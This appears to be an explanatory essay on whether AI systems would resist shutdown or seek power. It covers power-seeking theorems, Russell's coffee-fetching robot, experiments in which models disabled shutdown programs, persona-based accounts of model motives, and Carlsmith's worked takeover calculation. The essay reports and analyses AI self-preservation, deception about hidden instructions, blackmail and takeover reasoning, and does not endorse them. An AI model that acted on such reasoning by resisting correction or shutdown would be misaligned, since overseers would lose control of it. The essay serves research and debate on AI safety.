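Better thinking improves decisions about nearly anything, so Omohundro expects AI systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. An agent that would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and a third to swap juice for tea ends up with the drink it started with and three pennies less. Bostrom is more cautious. He points out that a clever bookmaker could similarly exploit an agent's inconsistent beliefs, but that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain. A sea squirt larva, for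 example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials, but which technology is better depends on who is judging. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good reason to, because the looms made their skills worthless.

Bostrom's boldest claims are about resources. He argues that an AI with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, and that by launching one self-copying spacecraft it could begin to settle a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences around it and computers to work out how best to run it. He limits the claim to agents that have such technology and no serious rivals. For other agents, expansion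 may use more resources than it gains, or rivals may already hold everything within reach.

Even an AI with a modest goal could keep gathering resources. One that wants only to make 32 paperclips could use them to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that it made a mistake, and each check removes 99% of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.0099, the second by 0.000099 and the third by 0.00000099. If checking has no downside for the AI, it never has a reason to stop. If each check is as bad for it as a 0.00001 drop in its chance of success, it stops after two. But the downside has to be something the AI cares about, and an AI that cares only about 32 paperclips would not mind wasting electricity.

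Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims file their tax returns because not filing would bring trouble that gets in the way of those aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. He also warns that an AI's good behaviour could likewise be a way to achieve its aims. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while this helps it calculate, and turn on them once it expects to calculate more digits without them.

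### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) expressed part of this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a small example in the spirit of their theorem, a robot can either let its owner switch it off or keep running and later do one of three things: sort the mail, water a greenhouse or copy an old archive. We don't know its final goal, so we give each of the four outcomes, including being off, a random value between 0 and 100, drawn independently from the same distribution.

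Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so switching off is best for a quarter of the possible goals and staying on is best for three quarters. With 99 things to do instead of three, staying on would be best for 99% of goals. Survival itself has no value under any of these goals. Staying on is usually best only because it leaves more outcomes available.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given position as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many goals:

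POWER(position) = average over goals of (best value reachable from that position)

If every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, the robot's power when off is 50, the average of a single draw. While running, it can choose the best of three draws, which averages 75.

The theorem itself doesn't depend on independent draws. Take any four different values, say 90, 60, 40 and 10. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and only 6 of these give the 90 to being off. In the other 18, the robot should stay on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this under the following conditions:

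- The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. What happens next depends only on the present state, the agent's action and chance, and the agent's reward depends on the states it visits.
- The agent acts optimally, so it always finds the course of action with the highest reward.
- The environment has a certain symmetry. If we relabel its states, everything the agent could reach through one action must match a part of what it could reach through the other. In the example, we can swap "off" with "sort the mail".
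- For the result about where agents end up, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so delays on the way cost it nothing.

Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many ways of arranging its rewards among the states favour the action that leads to the larger set of final outcomes as favour the other action.

The condition about delay matters a lot. Suppose the robot has to wait one step longer for the three tasks than for being off, gains nothing in between, and values a reward half as much for each step of delay. It should then stay on only if half of the best task's value exceeds the value of being off. If every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, this is true for 37.5% of goals, so most robots this impatient would switch off.

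How much the outcomes differ also matters. If the robot cares only about whether it is on, it values all three tasks equally, so there are effectively two outcomes, and staying on is best for only half of the goals.

### Survival as an evolved want

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended the opposite view in their *Scientific American* article *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They think we expect intelligent machines to want to dominate us because our own species is both intelligent and inclined to dominate. Natural selection gave us both traits, since animals that failed to survive and compete left few descendants. A machine can be intelligent without that history, and they argue that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do.

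In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives this view a fuller biological basis. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if the process stops. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river does nothing about a drought. Natural selection has equipped organisms with internal checks that reject a bad action before it can kill them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling these checks vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. They have accumulated over billions of years and range from cell membranes that keep out toxins to pain, fear and attachment.

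An AI system produces answers for people, and its goals come from them. It doesn't rebuild itself. If a data centre lost power, the staff would restore it and the AI would do nothing. Developers and customers also favour systems they find useful, which Heylighen thinks makes AI more likely to flatter people than to fight them. He is more worried about chatbots that encourage users' delusions.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also thinks that today's systems have no motives of their own. He called them "sequence completion engines, internally hollow" in a September 2026 essay, described in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*. But he told the BBC that month, as Eastern Eye reported, that companies that keep developing AI able to create its own objectives, earn money and own assets are in effect "seeding a new silicon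 species". He had no doubt that it would compete with us for resources.

Suleyman's essay mainly criticized Anthropic, whose document on Claude's values discusses whether Claude might have welfare and rights. CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* quotes his argument that something more intelligent than all of humanity would be hard enough to control. If it also believed it had rights, he wrote, control "may well be impossible". Microsoft is pursuing very advanced AI too, but Suleyman says the company would give up some autonomy in its systems to keep control of them.

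Suleyman's warning is closer to the first view than it may seem. If a system with its own objectives and money would certainly compete with us, then nobody has to build in a wish to survive or dominate. A long-term goal and the ability to pursue it would be enough. Suleyman treats such objectives as something companies can withhold, whereas Omohundro thinks even the goal of winning at chess is enough.

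### The robot that fetches coffee

Zador and LeCun's article led to an argument on Facebook, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Somebody might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. If there is a 1% chance that it will be switched off, the robot succeeds 99% of the time without pressing the button and 100% of the time if it presses it. The best plan for fetching coffee therefore includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct.

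LeCun answered that it would be very stupid to give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that designers would add terms to its objective to protect people. In the example, the robot will leave the button alone if getting the coffee adds 1 to its score and harming someone subtracts more than 0.01.

Russell is right that an ordinary goal can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, without anyone building that reason in. Another want can outweigh it, as LeCun says, but that want has to cover the right cases. A robot that only minds injuring people might instead lock them out to avoid being shut down. An engineer can also write down and edit the objective of LeCun's robot, while developers have to instil any such want in a language model through training. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how unreliable training is, instilling it is the hard part.

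Heylighen himself describes a similar case. A user who is about to lose their job asks an AI for help, and the AI looks for incriminating facts to blackmail the boss with. It is only trying to help and has no drive to dominate anybody. Heylighen thinks developers can train systems not to do anything so obviously wrong, so he too relies on training to make the AI want to avoid such behavior.

### Too many possibilities to plan for

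Another of Heylighen's arguments against convergence is that computation is limited, and a machine that judged every possible step by a single final goal would have far too much to compare. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers.

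This is his version of what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant. Living things can do this because they have many separate wants, which direct their attention to what matters. Language models do it by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have neither kind of help. To remove every obstacle to making them, it would have to consider rust, termites, floods and every living person, and then how its solutions interfere with one another, as when replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust.

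This rules out a perfect planner, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on one. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without examining every possible game. An AI needs little reasoning to work out that it can't finish a task after someone turns it off. Uncertainty can even make all-purpose resources more attractive. A traveller who doesn't know what to expect brings money because it is useful in many situations, and a machine that can't predict its obstacles has the same reason to gather resources.

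Heylighen's argument is stronger when it concerns which plans a system will generate. He expects that a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest human flesh as a raw material. Nothing it has learned makes the idea plausible, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. A model might also never generate a plan to seize power, however useful that would be. But many ordinary human plans include saving money, getting access to more computers and making sure that the work can continue, so there is no reason to expect a model that favours plausible steps to leave these out.

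### Goals that nobody draws at random

The robot in the earlier example gets its goal at random, but developers train their systems toward particular behaviour. Suppose training gives switching off on request a value of 95, while the values of the three tasks remain random, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Switching off is then best whenever all three tasks fall below 95, which happens for 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the goals, up from 25% before training. The theorem is still true, because most rearrangements of the robot's values produce a robot that would stay on, but developers don't have to build robots with those rearranged values.

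The same calculation gives some support to the other side. With 99 possible tasks, at least one will almost always have a value above 95, so switching off is best for less than 1% of the goals. A want strong enough to keep a system obedient in a simple setting might therefore not be strong enough in a world with many more opportunities. This assumes the 99 values are independent, but in practice a system that cares little for one task might care little for many similar ones.

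The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that a rational agent with random desires would favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that leave it more choices later. It would favour leaving less to chance because a gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it is rarely the highest when there are many options. Gallow finds no general preference for the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Resources often keep options open, but an AI that seized a power station would also start a conflict with an uncertain result, and the preference for leaving less to chance weighs against doing so. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

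Another philosopher, David Thorstad (2024), argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems don't establish that AI systems would disempower humanity. One reason for caution is that Turner and colleagues define power so broadly that it covers gains far smaller than overthrowing a government. In their sense, a robot usually gains power when it moves from a room with one exit to a room with three.

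In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He thinks there is some truth in it but that it may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its final goals. For example, a ship gives more power than a laboratory to someone who wants to cross an ocean, but less to someone who wants to cure a disease. This problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of getting almost complete control, since it would then have both. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is a better guide to such agents. Bostrom makes his boldest claims about a similar case, an AI without serious rivals.

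Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) had already addressed the objection about training in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*. Training limits which goals an agent can have learned, but many different goals would have earned the same rewards in training and can lead to different choices in new situations. If the agent faces shutdown in a new situation, training hasn't settled how it values the outcomes there, so those values can again be treated as randomly drawn. Krakovna and Kramár prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

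Critics' objection to the lottery argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's view also applies to the theorem. Training may favour some of the goals that fit the rewards over others, and it might favour a willingness to stop. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addressed a different weakness by extending the theorem to agents that don't act optimally, provided that changing some setting can redirect them toward other outcomes. The result is still about most settings, not the settings that training produces. Turner has since warned against using the theorems as evidence about how today's systems will behave.

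A more limited claim than Omohundro's survives these criticisms. A system has a reason to resist shutdown if it has a goal that takes time, can work out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal, and has no stronger desire that favours stopping. A language model that answers one question and stops hardly meets the first condition. An agent that works for days on an open-ended task may well meet the first two, in which case its reason to resist depends on whether it has a stronger desire that favours stopping.

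### What would count as evidence

If Bostrom is right, systems with very different goals should protect themselves when this helps with the goal and not otherwise. An evolved drive works differently. A frightened animal runs from a predator whether or not it has anything left to do that day. Three simple tests would help to separate the possibilities, for a system that has no other reason to accept or resist shutdown:

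| Situation | Survival is only a means | There is a drive to survive | Survival doesn't matter to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would leave a task unfinished | Resists | Resists | Accepts |
| The task is complete | Accepts | Resists | Accepts |
| A copy will finish the task | Accepts | May resist | Accepts |

Zador, LeCun and Heylighen could point to capable systems that work on long tasks and let people stop them despite having many chances to avoid shutdown. Bostrom's supporters could reply that a weak AI would also accept shutdown if it expected resistance to fail. This is reasonable, but it means that obedience in a weak system is little evidence for or against Bostrom's thesis. A system that protected itself after finishing its task would be a problem for both sides, since neither evolution nor its current goal would explain that drive.

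Several research groups have put language models in invented situations where people were about to shut them down or replace them, and some models interfered. In many of these experiments, the instructions could explain the behaviour. A model told to finish a task, or to pursue a goal at all costs, may disable a shutdown program because it treats the task as the more important instruction. When researchers made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, models often interfered much less or not at all, though interference persisted in some tests.

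Zador and LeCun could accept such results, because a model could produce them by following a badly worded order, without a survival instinct. Omohundro could accept them too, since an order to finish a task gives the model a goal, and he predicted that a machine with such a goal would resist being turned off. To learn more, experimenters would have to vary the task, the wording of the instructions and what the model stands to lose, one at a time. They would also have to check that the model isn't only repeating a familiar story about a defiant machine, as Claude Opus 4 seems to have done when it wrote about paperclips.

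## The case that a mind trained on human writing will want human-like things

When Claude Opus 4 wrote about making paperclips, it was repeating something people had written. Some researchers think that most of what a language model wants comes from human writing in a similar way. Today's AI systems have no ancestors for us to study, but people wrote nearly all of their training data. If these researchers are right, we could predict what the systems want from what people and fictional characters want. Forecasters would call those people and characters a reference class, meaning a set of known cases.

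### How a predictor comes to have a character

To predict text well, a network has to model the people who wrote it as well as the characters in it. To continue an argument on a web forum, for example, it has to estimate what each person believes, what they want and how easily they lose their temper. Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained network to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters.

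Such a network is not yet an assistant, and it might continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in human writing. Developers can get a crude assistant without changing any parameters by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, which made another helpful answer the most likely continuation.

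Post-training then changes the parameters so that the network produces this character without the samples, and it makes the character's personality more definite. On the persona account, each training example is evidence about who the character is, so developers should ask what sort of person would reply like that.

Suppose a company tells its model to keep some instructions confidential, and a user asks to see them. The model could say that it has no instructions, or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but only the denial is a lie. Imagine that the network starts with a 90% probability that the assistant is candid and a 10% probability that it lies when lying is convenient. A candid assistant would deny having instructions 1% of the time, and a liar 50% of the time. If training rewards the denial, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light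 of evidence, gives:

P(liar | denial) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85

Now suppose training rewards saying "I can't share them", which candid assistants do 60% of the time and liars 30%. The probability that the assistant is a liar then falls from 10% to about 5%. Marks and colleagues recommend training models to give this reply, because a model that learns to tell one convenient lie may become more likely to tell other lies.

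These numbers are invented, and gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat post-training as only a revision of probabilities. But the idea explains some odd results, such as models that learned one bad habit and then behaved badly in unrelated ways. It also explains why context matters. Praising a child for playing a bully in the school play teaches the child to act, whereas praise for actual bullying would teach the child to bully.

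Plain description can shape the character too. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a network on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the network to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had never trained it on examples of this. So what people write about AI might affect how an AI behaves as well as what it knows.

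### From simulators to persona selection

In 2022, a writer using the name janus published "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. The essay distinguished a language model from the characters in its output, much as we distinguish the laws of physics from the things they govern. If a model writes a story about a schemer, the character is the one scheming, not the model. The following year, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors developed a similar idea in "Role play with large language models". They suggested that we can use words like "wants" and "believes" for the part a model is playing, without assuming that the model wants or believes anything in the way a person does. They also warned that this distinction may not protect anyone, because a system that can act in the world can do real harm by playing a character who will do anything to survive, even if the system itself has no fear of death.

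Marks and colleagues named their 2026 version the persona selection model and don't claim that the basic idea is original. Some of the evidence they collected for it comes from inside the networks. Researchers can identify patterns of activity that go with particular traits, such as sarcasm. If they artificially switch on a pattern that is active when the network processes text about sarcastic people, the assistant becomes sarcastic too. Another pattern distinguishes the assistant from other characters. It exists even before post-training, when it is associated with helpful, professional humans.

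In one study, fewer than 1% of the patterns were specific to the post-trained model, which suggests that post-training mostly reuses what the network already has. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may be missing some new patterns, because patterns that come from human writing may be easier for people to recognise than those that appear later.

### What we should expect if the account is right

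The persona account predicts that a dangerous AI would have human faults, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. It would be more like a bad person than like Mink, the imaginary chatbot that came to prefer puppets talking nonsense.

A network trained on many accounts of mistreated workers could produce an assistant who resents its own treatment. This makes it harder to dismiss the story of machines taking revenge, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject because a machine can lack the neural machinery that makes people vengeful. Because of this risk, Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. They doubt that training it to deny having feelings would solve the problem, since the network might learn to model the assistant as having feelings and hiding them.

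Assistants show emotions that nobody seems to have trained into them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Some human-like behavior is deliberate, however. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational and warm.

Other behaviour doesn't look human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, answered "No", then apologised and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think that in such cases the network is trying and failing to portray a sensible assistant. They compare it to an actor whose director has given inconsistent instructions about a character.

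This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can always be explained as a poor portrayal of a human-like character. A better test is to change the text a network is trained on and see whether its behaviour changes as the account predicts.

### Changing what a network reads about AI

A network that has to portray an AI assistant will draw on what it has read about AI, including stories about the Terminator and the murderous computer HAL 9000, and a large technical literature on how AI might deceive its makers. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. In 2025 Alex Turner wrote about "self-fulfilling misalignment", the possibility that writing about misaligned AI helps to produce such AI.

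*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training four networks that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on at least 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, most material about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the main training text, was replaced with other text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI chose badly in one network's documents and well in the other's. The invented documents made up about 1% of these two networks' training text.

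The researchers then gave the networks 4,174 dilemmas, each with one good and one bad option. In one, the AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. The invented documents dealt with situations similar to 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect spread to them.

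| What the network read | Bad choices in dilemmas like those in the documents | Bad choices in other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the documents made the network worse, since someone tossing a coin would choose badly half the time, and there was no rise in the other dilemmas. The good examples had a much larger effect, which spread to the other dilemmas. They also worked far better than removing material about AI. This may be because many of the good examples showed an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, while the network trained on the filtered text had read almost nothing about such choices.

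All four networks then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network trained on good examples kept its advantage, choosing badly 9% of the time compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the network trained on bad examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a network has already learned to represent it. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that more descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant after post-training, but this happened with only some ways of adding the documents.

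Good examples could be added late in training and still help. In a separate comparison after post-training, a network that read them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that read them only in an extra stage at the very end. The good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

*Alignment Pretraining* is good evidence that portrayals of AI can change which option a network predicts an AI assistant will choose. It's weaker evidence about what a capable assistant would do over a long task. The networks were small, they only picked between two written answers, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. In that kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and whatever behaviour earned a reward is strengthened. A sceptic could say these networks learned which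 answer is expected, much as the cube-maker could pass an ethics exam. On the persona account, though, what the network expects of the assistant largely determines how the assistant behaves.

### Writing a new character for Claude

If models come to resemble the characters in their training text, developers may have to write some better ones. Few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off, work alongside many copies of themselves or manage without lasting memories. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's constitution, the company's document on Claude's values, as partly an attempt to provide such a character.

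Anthropic published Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgment in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic had already used an earlier version of the document in Claude's training. In his blog post *Claude's new constitution*, Simon Willison recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the text in training.

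In its constitution, Anthropic calls sophisticated models "a genuinely novel kind of entity". The Decoder reported that Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as neither a science-fiction robot nor a digital human, and to approach its existence with curiosity. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the document uses the pronoun "it" in a special sense, and Anthropic allows that Claude may come to prefer another. But Anthropic also writes of Claude's "virtue" and "wisdom", because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts anyway and thinks some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging.

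Claude can be in a new situation and still think about it using human concepts, just as the first person to live on Mars would use concepts learned on Earth. But human concepts don't guarantee human wants, since the constitution asks Claude to apply them to a life that no human has led.

Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude to humans, such as an experienced senior professional trusted to use judgment, because it argues that these comparisons create risks for users and for the debate on how to govern AI. The comparisons also complicate the evidence for the persona account, because Anthropic trains Claude on them. If Claude behaves like a thoughtful colleague, this may show that the training worked rather than that human writing produces such characters by itself.

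### The actor behind the part

A network that can play almost any character might have wants that none of its characters share, just as an actor can play Hamlet without wanting to avenge anyone. People who worry about this sometimes draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues also describe the opposite view, in which the network is like an operating system that merely runs the characters and wants nothing. They are unsure which view is closer to the truth.

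If there were a strong hidden agent, we might expect to see signs of it when the assistant isn't speaking, but mostly we don't. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued the file. But in the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its preferred task even though it was completing the user's words. A shoggoth theorist could say that the network itself has preferences, while others could say that the assistant's traits have carried over into whatever the network writes.

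A want could also arise from the way a network chooses between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives people even though neither character is lying, so we could understand both characters perfectly and still miss the deception. Similarly, training for user engagement could produce a network that switches characters until one holds the user's attention, even if no character wants that. Marks and colleagues expect the switching rule to be simple enough that we could probably guess its goal from the training.

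Reinforcement learning raises a larger doubt. In 2017, researchers showed that networks could start from random parameters and reach superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Any goals those networks had didn't come from human characters. If companies train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, what the models want may depend less on what they read.

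Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what is already there, just as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. A network that can already portray people pursuing goals can use that ability to pursue goals itself, and most of what companies train assistants to do is something a helpful person could do. Marks and colleagues didn't notice the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only an impression from people who build these systems, and they accept that it could change. They think the account might fail for an AI that learned to run hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings, because no human character does anything similar.

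### Does strangeness matter?

Even a small difference between an AI's wants and ours could be disastrous if the AI has great power. For example, an AI that valued everything people enjoy except variety might repeat one excellent experience forever.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) shortly before joining Anthropic, finds it plausible that today's training methods produce strange wants. In one of his examples, an OpenAI model reasoning about whether to cheat kept repeating phrases like "they parted illusions". But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from strange wants to catastrophe.

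Their argument, as he reads it, is about an AI that can remake the world as it likes. He agrees that such an AI would need almost exactly the right values, but points out that even an AI with perfect values would have a reason to take over, since it could do more good with more power. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions safely and refuse either to seize power or to resist shutdown, and he thinks they could do this without wanting the same future we do.

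The wants that matter most here are about actions rather than long-term outcomes. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie today even if telling it would save her from telling five later, because she isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies. Similarly, an AI could refuse to resist shutdown without calculating which choice would lead to the fewest acts of resistance.

Carlsmith then imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some unusual cases, which need not be a disaster. Two honest people may disagree about whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, and we could still trust both with our savings. An image classifier can recognise cats in a non-human way, and misidentify pictures specially altered in ways that wouldn't fool a person, yet still identify most new photographs correctly. Drawing the most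 cat-like picture possible would require a much better concept of a cat. Carlsmith thinks refusing to take over is more like recognising a cat than drawing the most cat-like one, and that nobody has shown that a slightly wrong concept would usually lead to a catastrophic choice.

He also disputes the claim that an AI with many odd wants will have at least one that is impossible to satisfy, which will drive it to take over. Such a want gives the AI a reason to try, but other wants can outweigh it. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10, a failed one at −50, and following instructions at 0. It also considers any attempt bad in itself, at −2. With a 99% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 − 2 = 7.4, so it tries. With a 70% chance, an attempt is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 − 2 = −10, so it follows instructions instead. If it valued the attempt itself at −20, it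 would refuse even if success were certain. So people can reduce the danger by making a takeover harder as well as by changing what the AI wants.

The comparison with cats has a weakness, which Carlsmith partly recognises. An AI trying to make money within the law has a reason to look for profitable actions that its concept of lawbreaking misses, whereas new photographs of cats aren't chosen to exploit gaps in the classifier. If the AI searches hard enough, it will find unusual cases far more often than it would by chance. At a talk Carlsmith gave in December 2025, a questioner made a similar point about people, who may agree on everyday choices but disagree sharply once they search for the very best option. Carlsmith agreed that intense search was a reason to worry, though he thought it might matter less for an AI that rejects certain actions outright.

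He also asks critics to learn from good behaviour as well as bad. When he wrote the essay, he knew of models that had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen a model conclude that its ideal world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore scheme to take over. Such reasoning might still appear in more capable systems, and a system good at scheming might not write it down.

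Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on superhuman systems with strange, poorly understood wants. He hopes that developers can test each system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it the chance to do serious harm. In his talk, he compared this to working with a digital copy of a human brain, and said we should get to know the copy well before giving it an important job or a drug that makes it smarter.

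Human-like wants could bring their own dangers. Developers test AI systems constantly, retrain them and switch them off, which Carlsmith points out would be a very strange position for a human to be in. A system with a thoroughly human character might object to that treatment, while one unusually indifferent to its own survival might not.

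## Is training more like natural selection or like breeding?

Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet it produced people who eat ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning about AI, but the warning applies only if training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter. Some of their critics think training is more like breeding dogs or cattle, and breeders often get roughly what they want. Others would drop both comparisons and study AI systems directly.

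| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genomes in a population | The mix of genomes in a population | The parameters of one network |
| Who chooses the environment | Nobody | Mostly the breeder | The developers, who choose the texts and tasks |
| How direct the feedback is | Very indirect: an animal leaves more or fewer descendants | Indirect: the breeder picks parents by the traits she notices | Very direct in pretraining, less so in reinforcement learning |
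| Whether the selector looks ahead | No | Yes, as far as the breeder understands the animal | The update rule doesn't, but the developers can |

Feedback differs so much between the stages of training that no single comparison fits them all. In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer for every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may take a thousand steps to repair a program and then get a single pass or fail. If it passes, training may strengthen all of those steps, including the useless ones. Natural selection is similar, since an animal that survives a hard winter passes on its useless genes along with the useful ones.

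### Genomes and brains

Natural selection affects brains indirectly, by changing how common different genes are. The genes help to build a brain, which then learns from its own pleasures, pains and surprises. In most species, what an animal has learned is lost when it dies.

Some critics of the evolution comparison think people don't want fitness because natural selection works far more slowly than brains learn. On the conservative assumption that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.3 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Selection could set up a few rewards, such as the taste of sugar, but it could not correct what each brain learned from them. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network itself, and each update builds on the previous one.

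These critics compare gradient descent to the learning a person does in one lifetime, which also changes a neural network gradually in response to errors and rewards. On this view, asking what an AI will want is like asking how rewards and experience shape a person's adult values. Developers have one advantage over parents, because they choose what to reward, while a child may find bullying or cheating rewarding whatever its parents think.

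The ice cream example also looks different on this account. People today learned what to like while growing up near supermarkets. That isn't quite the case people fear with AI, in which a system finishes its training and then meets a situation unlike any it has seen. The parallel still partly holds, because the inherited taste for sugar stayed fixed while the food around it changed.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, adds that selection could not have succeeded, because a genome would have to make every adult, whatever their upbringing, want something as abstract as the spread of their genes. Developers would have a similar problem if they tried to set an AI's values only by choosing the network's layout and training settings, which nobody does. A language model also learns concepts such as honesty during pretraining, so post-training can build on them. A model that has the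 concept of honesty won't necessarily care about it, but having the concept removes an obstacle that natural selection could not overcome.

The essay also denies that people have strayed so far from what selection favoured. Selection favours the spread of traits, and copies of DNA count only if they produce new individuals with those traits. Otherwise animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take little effort. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, and the essay counts this as wanting their genes to spread. A commenter replied that people have children at a rate far above chance but far below what is possible, and that they would probably call an AI misaligned if it followed its training signal only that closely.

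### The case for breeding

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a fairly weak comparison, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He prefers animal breeding, which he thinks supports a different and much more tentative conclusion. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive.

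A breeder also chooses the conditions in which she judges her animals. Shepherds kept the dogs that worked well around sheep, so it would be odd to call a sheepdog a failure for not wanting to maximise its descendants. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI model hasn't failed just because it doesn't want high reward for its own sake. Its developers used reward to get certain behaviour, so they should judge the model by how close its behaviour comes to what they intended.

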